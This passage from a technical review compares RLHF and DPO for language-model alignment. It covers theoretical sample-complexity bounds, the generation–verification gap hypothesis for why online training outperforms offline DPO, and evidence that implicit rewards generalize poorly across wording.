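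In the test with a weak reward model, the two methods also received feedback of different quality. The RLHF reward model learned from a fixed dataset, while online DPO used the true reward to judge fresh responses, so better labels may explain part of online DPO's advantage. The theorems for a single weak class mostly concern offline DPO, which these tests did not include. The tests also used a regression on reward differences instead of PPO to make training more stable.

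The experiments therefore support the predicted direction of the effects when capacity is deliberately removed from a small model. They don't show which class is too weak in a large language model, or by how much. Freezing layers makes a class smaller, but nobody knows whether the full class contained the best policy. Shi and colleagues argue that in practice the policy class is more likely than the reward class to be too weak, because a policy's choice of each token has to account for the rest of the response, while a reward model scores the finished text.

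### Limited data and the choice of measure

Nika and colleagues had earlier compared the methods with n comparisons, a linear reward with d_R features and log-linear policies with d_P features. In a log-linear policy, the probability of a response is proportional to the exponential of a linear score. They measure performance by the true reward lost relative to the best possible policy, without subtracting a KL penalty. If both classes contain their targets, the bounds are of order

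RLHF: βK + √(d_R/n)

DPO: βK + d_P/(βn)

where K is the KL divergence of the best policy from the reference policy. These formulas leave out constants, logarithms and factors for how well the data cover the features.

Suppose there are 100 features of each kind and 10,000 comparisons, and the best policy always gives a response that the reference policy gives 1 percent of the time, so K is 4.6. Making β very small lowers RLHF's bound to about 0.1. But a very small β makes DPO's bound large, because β also appears in the denominator of the bound's second term. DPO's bound is lowest at a β of about 0.05, where it is 0.43.

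For a fixed β, the second term shrinks like 1/n for DPO but only like 1/√n for RLHF. Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO seems to do better when comparisons greatly outnumber features, and RLHF when data are scarce. But if the reward and the policy use the same features, their classes match except for the limits on weight size. Both methods then return the same policy for the same β, so the tighter bound applies to both. Shi and colleagues likewise find no difference in sample complexity in this setting. The dimensions can differ, however, when the reward needs fewer features than the policy.

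The equivalence also assumes exact optimization. For gradient descent with n = 10,000 and β = 0.1, the bounds of Nika and colleagues imply that the optimization error halves about every 7,000 steps for the reward model and every 69,000 steps for DPO. These are guarantees for particular step sizes, so actual training may be faster.

If the true reward isn't linear, the RLHF bound has the constant extra term described earlier. Nika and colleagues argue that DPO can shrink the extra term in its own bound by lowering β as the data grow. That term is β times the KL divergence between the best log-linear policy and the best penalized policy overall. But they also assume that the policy class contains the best penalized policy, which already makes the term zero. Without that assumption, their conclusion can fail. In the example with rewards of 1, 1 and 0, the term is about β log 2, which goes to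 zero as β does, but DPO still writes the bad summary a third of the time at every β.

Shi and colleagues score a policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty because RLHF and DPO are both designed to maximize that quantity. Subtracting the penalty removes βK from the comparison and makes β part of the goal instead of a setting that each method can tune. The choice of measure matters only if the two methods return different policies, in which case it can change which one scores higher. In one of their examples, the rewards are 1, 1 and 0, and the policy class allows only t ≥ 10. DPO returns t = 10, while RLHF fits a reward with doubled differences and returns t = 20. DPO scores higher by about 0.000005 with the penalty at β = 0.1, but RLHF scores higher by about 0.00005 on true reward alone.

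## Does a simple reward explain why online methods do better?

RLHF and DPO return the same policy if they search the same reward functions and optimize exactly. In practice, training on fresh samples usually works better than training on a fixed dataset, even when a fixed reward model scores the samples and nobody collects new labels. Either reward models learn more than policies do from the same comparisons, or fresh samples help for some reason other than new information about preferences.

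### Early evidence of a gap

Tang and colleagues compared online and offline training while keeping almost everything else equal. Both versions used IPO, a loss related to DPO's. In the online version, the current policy generated both responses, and a preference model fitted to the offline dataset picked the winner. A much larger preference model, with 11 billion parameters, replaced human raters in labelling the offline dataset and judging the trained policies.

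The online runs reached higher peak win rates than the offline runs on all four datasets, which covered summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and open-ended chat. They also generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting model. The gap was widest for summarization and helpfulness. Tuning can't explain the online runs' advantage, since the researchers tried many settings for the offline runs and only one for the online ones.

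They then tested whether online training does better because its responses are more varied. They saved every pair that an online run had generated. Training on these pairs in their original order repeats the online run, because every update is the same. Training on them in random order was little better than training on the original dataset, except on the chat data. More varied responses therefore can't be the whole explanation. Shuffling the pairs slightly did no harm, which suggests that each pair should come from a policy close to the current one.

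Better responses didn't help either. The win rate stayed low when the offline dataset was built from the responses of fully trained online policies. Pairs worked better if at least one response came from the starting model. Larger policies, with up to 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap between offline and online methods only slowly.

How much the order of the pairs matters also depends on the loss. When the loss trained the model only to imitate the winning response, online training still beat offline training on most datasets, but offline training on the shuffled online pairs did about as well as online training.

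### Why fresh samples shouldn't help

The preference model that scores the fresh samples learned only from the old labels. Swamy and colleagues point out that, given a reward model, one could in principle compute the best policy without drawing any samples.

They also prove that fresh samples have no effect on average in SPIN if the loss is linear. SPIN treats human-written responses as winners and the policy's own samples as losers. A policy's probabilities always add up to 1, so the average gradient of its log-probabilities over its own samples is zero. The expected update is therefore the same as in ordinary fine-tuning on the human responses.

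### Searching only the policies for simple rewards

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging an output is often simpler than producing one, a difference called the generation–verification gap. In a maze, for example, a reward function only has to pick out routes that reach the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy needs the right direction in every cell.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proposes that the first stage of RLHF finds a fairly simple reward function, which can be learned from relatively few comparisons. Reinforcement learning then has to consider only the policies optimal for simple rewards. DPO searches all the policies its network can represent, including many that are optimal only for very complicated rewards.

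A theorem makes the second half of this precise. It applies to any set of simple rewards and the restricted set of policies that are optimal for them. RLHF returns the policy in the restricted set that best fits the preference data, provided that the policy class contains the exact optimum for the fitted reward and that the best-fitting policy's implicit reward is itself one of the simple rewards. DPO would give the same result if it searched only the restricted set, but nobody knows how to impose that restriction without first fitting a simple reward.

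The theorem assumes a set of simple rewards, and the sizes of the reward and policy classes don't determine which rewards belong to it. If the reward class matches the policy class, the two contain equally many functions, so the bound for finite classes requires the same number of comparisons for both. Developers usually build the reward model and the policy from nearly the same network, and the reward model can be as large as the policy. The hypothesis therefore depends on training favouring simple functions within a huge class.

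This explanation also requires the reward to be simpler to express as a single score than as token probabilities. Suppose a reward takes 10,000 bits to express in a network with a scalar head and 50,000 bits in a policy network. With 92,900 noise-free comparisons, the description-length bound limits the error rate to 7 percent for the reward model and 37 percent for the policy. If training favoured the same functions in both networks, the equivalence theorem would apply again and the gap would disappear.

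Swamy and colleagues list several possible sources of such a bias, including gradient descent's tendency to find solutions with small weights. They don't measure the bias in reward models, and their argument doesn't depend on which source causes it.

### The summarization experiments

They tested the hypothesis by training Pythia language models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,900 comparisons of Reddit summaries from Stiennon and colleagues. The reward model and the policy started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and learned from the same comparisons.

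They trained the policy with the DPO loss in both the offline and the online condition, which removes the usual difference between DPO and PPO. For online DPO, they drew 25 summaries of each post from the starting policy, ranked them with the reward model, and paired the highest with the lowest. They drew all the samples in one batch before training, so none came from later versions of the policy.

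Online DPO had a higher win rate than offline DPO after the same number of updates, with GPT-4o as the judge. Starting from the offline policy, a round of online DPO also did better than a second pass of offline DPO over the data. To check that the policy wasn't just exploiting biases in GPT-4o's judgments, the researchers measured how well it fitted the preference data, with a penalty for drifting from the reference policy. The extra round of online DPO improved that score too.

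When they trained both methods on smaller and smaller fractions of the comparisons, online DPO stayed ahead by 10 to 12 percentage points. This is well beyond the uncertainty of about 2 points in a single win rate measured on 600 test prompts. The hypothesis implies that the gap would vanish with unlimited data, because the comparisons would then determine the policy completely. Swamy and colleagues suggest that the dataset is far too small for that. A steady gap fits this reading, but also any explanation in which the amount of data doesn't matter.

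### Rival explanations

Song and colleagues offered a rival explanation, that DPO can't keep the policy close to the reference policy on responses outside the dataset. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap between online and offline methods. But both conditions in their experiments used the same regularizer, and HyPO's penalty on fresh samples did not fully close the gap.

Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, blame regularization in a different way. They prove that when DPO and similar losses improve the policy on prompts where the reference policy is bad, they also move it away from the optimum on prompts where the reference policy is already ideal. This may be a real defect, but it doesn't explain why RLHF does better, because the exact RLHF solution has the same problem: it shifts the reference probabilities on every prompt.

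Another possibility is that redundant samples make optimization easier, much as extra filled-in squares make a Sudoku easier even if the original ones already determine the answer. To test this, Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of pairs for online DPO by adding prompts from the fine-tuning dataset, but the win rate barely changed. This rules out a simple benefit from more pairs, but not a benefit from pairs that follow the policy as it changes, which the shuffling experiment by Tang and colleagues suggests.

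Reward models might also benefit more than policies from varied data. The original comparisons include summaries from many policies. To test this explanation, the researchers built a narrower dataset in which both summaries came from the starting model and GPT-4o picked the winner. With this dataset, online DPO from the starting model did about as well as offline DPO, but a further round of online DPO on top of the offline policy still raised the win rate.

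Swamy and colleagues take this experiment as support for their hypothesis because of the further round. The tie is harder to reconcile with it, since only online DPO learned through a reward model, as in the main experiment. The obvious difference is that both methods now trained on summaries from the starting model. That fits Tang and colleagues' finding that offline training improves when the data come from a policy close to the starting one. The further round also changed the reference policy from the starting model to the offline DPO policy, which let training move further from the starting model than a second pass of offline DPO could.

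The last rival explanation is that reward models generalize better to unfamiliar responses. Swamy and colleagues found that they do, but that they also do better on familiar ones. On held-out comparisons from the original dataset, a reward model with a scalar head had the best likelihood, followed by a policy trained as a reward model without a reference policy, and then DPO's implicit reward. The models ranked in the same order when picking the best of many summaries. The advantage already appears in ordinary prediction, so better generalization to unfamiliar responses can't be its root cause.

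### Making the gap disappear

Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of N summaries almost as well as reward models of the same size as the policy, and larger ones did no better. Swamy and colleagues take this as evidence that a simple reward is enough. The result shows that size didn't limit the reward models, though the amount or quality of the labels might have. It doesn't measure how complex a good policy has to be, so it doesn't show that judging summaries is simpler than writing them.

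Two further experiments were designed to remove the gap between judging and writing. In the first, the models wrote two-word summaries, limited to 5 tokens instead of 53. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs. On 6,000 test prompts, a round of online DPO now improved the offline policy's win rate by at most about 1 percentage point.

The other experiment made the reward more complicated by replacing the judge with ROUGE-L, a metric that essentially counts how many words of a summary appear in the same order in a human-written reference summary. A network that computes this reward has to store the reference summaries for every post, and a policy that stored them could write them out. Online DPO did not improve the score, but a second pass of offline DPO raised it slightly, so the policy still had room to improve.

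These are the strongest results for the hypothesis, because it predicted them and most of its rivals did not. But both experiments also changed other things. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full ones, so a fixed dataset covers them better, and the coverage theory would also predict a smaller gap. Among 25 two-word samples, many are likely to be identical, which leaves the reward model fewer distinct summaries to rank. In the ROUGE-L experiment, the reward model never receives the reference summary as an input, so it may have been inaccurate, and no online method does well with an inaccurate reward model, whatever the cause of its errors.

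The hypothesis also implies that the advantage of online training should vary between tasks. Swamy and colleagues expect it to grow for tasks that require longer planning, such as conversations with many turns. In experiments with invented facts, *The Future of Facts* (2026) finds that models can be better at verifying facts than at generating them, but only within a certain range of exposure to the facts during training. It also cites work on other tasks where models generate better than they verify.

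### What a policy has to represent

According to the simple-reward account, a policy is harder to learn than an ordinary reward, even though the policy's implicit reward can be the same function. Swamy and colleagues argue that this is because a policy has to anticipate the rest of the response whenever it chooses a token.

Shi and colleagues write out what the best policy needs at each step. For the beginning of a response, s, define

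q(s) = β log E[exp(r(x, y)/β)]

where the average is over the complete responses y that the reference policy would write after s. The best policy then multiplies the reference probability of each next token by exp(q/β), with q evaluated after adding that token, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This q is a soft Q-function, a measure of how good a step is that takes later steps into account.

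Suppose a summary has two words and its reward depends only on the second word, with a reward of 2 if that word is accurate and 0 otherwise. The reference policy picks an accurate second word 90 percent of the time after "Lost" and 10 percent of the time after "My". With β = 1, q is log(0.9e² + 0.1) ≈ 1.91 for "Lost" and log(0.1e² + 0.9) ≈ 0.49 for "My". If the reference policy starts with each word equally often, the best policy starts with "Lost" 80 percent of the time.

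A reward model only has to check the second word, while a policy also has to learn which first words tend to lead to accurate second words. This tendency depends on the reference policy as well as the reward, so a different reference policy would give different values of q for the same reward.

Finding the best policy for a reward therefore requires solving a planning problem, whereas a policy's implicit reward can be computed with just a logarithm. Swamy and colleagues conclude that DPO can't avoid the difficulty of learning to generate, even though its loss looks like that of a reward model. The policies that Tang and colleagues trained were certainly far from optimal. An optimal policy's implicit reward would rank the policy's own samples correctly, but the implicit rewards of their policies did no better than chance, within the margin of error, even after online training.

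### A sparse reward with a dense policy

Shi and colleagues turn this argument into a theorem about sample size. In their example, a response consists of two tokens, and each first token has d features, only k of which affect its reward. The reward for the second token is a single feature of the pair, and this feature includes a term that depends on all d features of the first token.

The reward model's input is the finished pair, which includes that term, so it has only k important weights to learn. But the policy has to choose the first token before the second exists. It can account for the second reward only if its weights for the first token include the same term. Those weights then depend on all d features, so the policy is dense even though the reward is sparse.

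To keep the proof manageable, Shi and colleagues assume that the weights for the second token are already known and that every response in the data repeats the same token twice. They measure the average squared error in reward differences on the compared pairs. With an ℓ1 penalty, the reward model's error after n comparisons is at most of order

√(k log d/n)

while DPO's error is at least of order

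d/n

With d = 1,000, k = 5 and 10,000 comparisons, these formulas give an upper limit of 0.06 on the reward model's error and a lower limit of 0.10 on DPO's error. If we ignore constants, the two limits are equal at n = d²/(k log d), or about 29,000 comparisons. With more data, the upper limit is above the lower limit, so the theorem no longer shows that the reward model is better. The lower limit also requires n to be at least of order d, so the theorem is informative only between roughly 1,000 and 29,000 comparisons.

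A second theorem compares the trained policies. RLHF's loss is at most of order (k log d/n)^(1/4) and DPO's is at least of order d/n, each multiplied by a factor that depends on the data. Without those factors, DPO's lower bound exceeds RLHF's upper bound only when there are fewer than about 3,100 comparisons.

The range is narrow partly because the reward model's error shrinks slowly as n grows. Under Yao and colleagues' stronger condition on the data, the error would be of order k log d/n, and the separation would hold no matter how large n became.

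A more serious limitation is that the lower bound treats the dense part of the policy's weights as unknown. Shi and colleagues state the bound for any estimator, but a learner can calculate the dense part from the reference policy and the features of the second token, without any labels. It could then apply the ℓ1 penalty to the difference between its weights and the dense part. Only k entries of that difference are nonzero, so the guarantee for the reward model would apply to the policy too. The theorem therefore separates reward learning only from DPO methods that don't make this correction. Ordinary DPO doesn't, and the calculation would be impractical for a real language model.

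Shi and colleagues also ran a test with GPT-2 Large on the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. They trained a reward model and a DPO policy on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, once with labels for the better response and once with labels for the safer one. As the number of comparisons fell, the reward model predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did. This agrees with the direction of the theorem, but they didn't examine whether the true reward was sparse, so anything that makes implicit rewards less accurate could have produced the same result.

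### Checking without generating

A policy can rank responses accurately without being able to write good ones. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* for tasks in which every response is either correct or incorrect. An implicit reward can score every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin δ even if training raises the total probability of correct responses by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). When δ equals β, this factor is about 2.7, so if the reference policy answers correctly once in a billion attempts, the trained policy may do so less than three times in a billion and still rank every correct response above every incorrect one.

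They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but computer scientists know of no fast general method for finding one. The researchers trained versions of the language model Pythia-1B to tell valid routes from invalid ones. On new networks, the implicit reward was right 99.3 percent of the time and the reward model with a scalar head was right 98.0 percent of the time. The policy behind the implicit reward never generated a valid route, even for the networks in its training data.

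If the difficulty of generating made implicit rewards inaccurate, this task should have shown it clearly. But an implicit reward can be accurate even when valid routes are hard to generate. Suppose a policy copies the reference policy until the last point of a route. If the finished route would be invalid, the policy halves the probability of that last point and moves the removed probability to text that never appears in a comparison. Its implicit reward is then 0 for valid routes and −β log 2 for invalid ones, so it ranks every compared pair correctly without any planning.

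The soft Q-function argument therefore applies to a policy whose implicit reward is right for all responses, including those that never appear in a comparison. A policy can minimize the DPO loss without meeting this condition, but it needs to meet it to write good responses, so the argument may still explain why DPO policies write worse ones. Razin and colleagues make the same distinction, accepting that a generation–verification gap may contribute to differences between policies trained with DPO and RLHF but denying that it explains why implicit rewards are less accurate on new comparisons.

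### Words or meanings

Their own explanation is that implicit rewards depend too much on the exact words of a response. Suppose "Yes" is preferred to "No" in the training data, and the learner then has to compare "Sure" with "Nope". A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden representation, and multiplies it by a separate set of weights for each possible next word. The DPO loss depends on the difference between the log-probabilities of "Yes" and "No". If the hidden representations stay fixed, training changes only the weights for those two words, so the comparison between "Sure" and "Nope" does not change.

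A reward model with a scalar head scores the hidden representation of the finished answer. If the network represents "Sure" much like "Yes", raising the score of one also raises the score of the other. For one-word responses and fixed representations, Razin and colleagues prove that the implicit reward stays at 50 percent accuracy throughout training on pairs of words not seen in training, while the reward model can rank them correctly if the representations are well organized.

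With longer responses, the implicit reward can even move in the wrong direction. Training that raises the probability of one word lowers the probability of other words that would fit in the same place, and these often have similar meanings. In a small experiment, the researchers wrote four responses that agree with a statement and four that disagree, and trained models to prefer agreement. Both kinds of reward model were perfectly accurate on the original wording. On paraphrases, the reward model with a scalar head was still perfectly accurate, but the implicit reward was right only about 2 percent of the time.

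They repeated the comparison with six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and two real datasets. The table gives average accuracy. For UltraFeedback, the new wording consists of paraphrases and translations into French and Spanish. For RewardMATH, a dataset of mathematics solutions, the new wording is another collection of mathematics problems.

| Training data | Test responses | Scalar head | Implicit reward |
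|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | New wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | New subject | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | New wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | New subject | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The mathematics results strongly support the explanation, because the implicit reward's accuracy drops to chance while the scalar-head model loses none. The UltraFeedback results are less clear, because new wording lowers the scalar-head model's accuracy by about 9 percentage points and the implicit reward's by only about 4. Razin and colleagues reply that even the ordinary test responses express familiar ideas in new words, so reliance on exact wording would already have lowered the implicit reward's accuracy on them. When models trained on UltraFeedback judged mathematics and code, the implicit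 reward was 10 percentage points more accurate than the scalar-head model, so scalar heads don't generalize better in every respect.

The researchers ruled out two other causes. The difference remained when they trained scalar-head models on the representations of all the intermediate tokens, and when they removed the reference policy from the implicit reward. They also found that scalar-head models scored different responses further apart. Earlier work had shown that this makes reinforcement learning easier, so it could help RLHF even when the two kinds of reward model are equally accurate.

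Shi and colleagues cite these accuracy figures in support of their theorem. Razin and colleagues object that the theorem relies on unusual reward models and on a fitting method designed for one particular true reward. The figures alone can't show which explanation is right, because implicit rewards would be less accurate under both.

The two-word summaries are a better test. Reliance on exact words should be at least as harmful in very short responses, and the theorem of Razin and colleagues concerns single-word responses. Yet the advantage of online training almost vanished for these summaries. Swamy and colleagues measured win rates in that experiment but did not report how accurately the implicit reward ranked unseen two-word summaries. That measurement would help separate the two explanations, because a large accuracy gap alongside equal win rates would mean that inaccurate implicit rewards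 are not why offline policies do worse.
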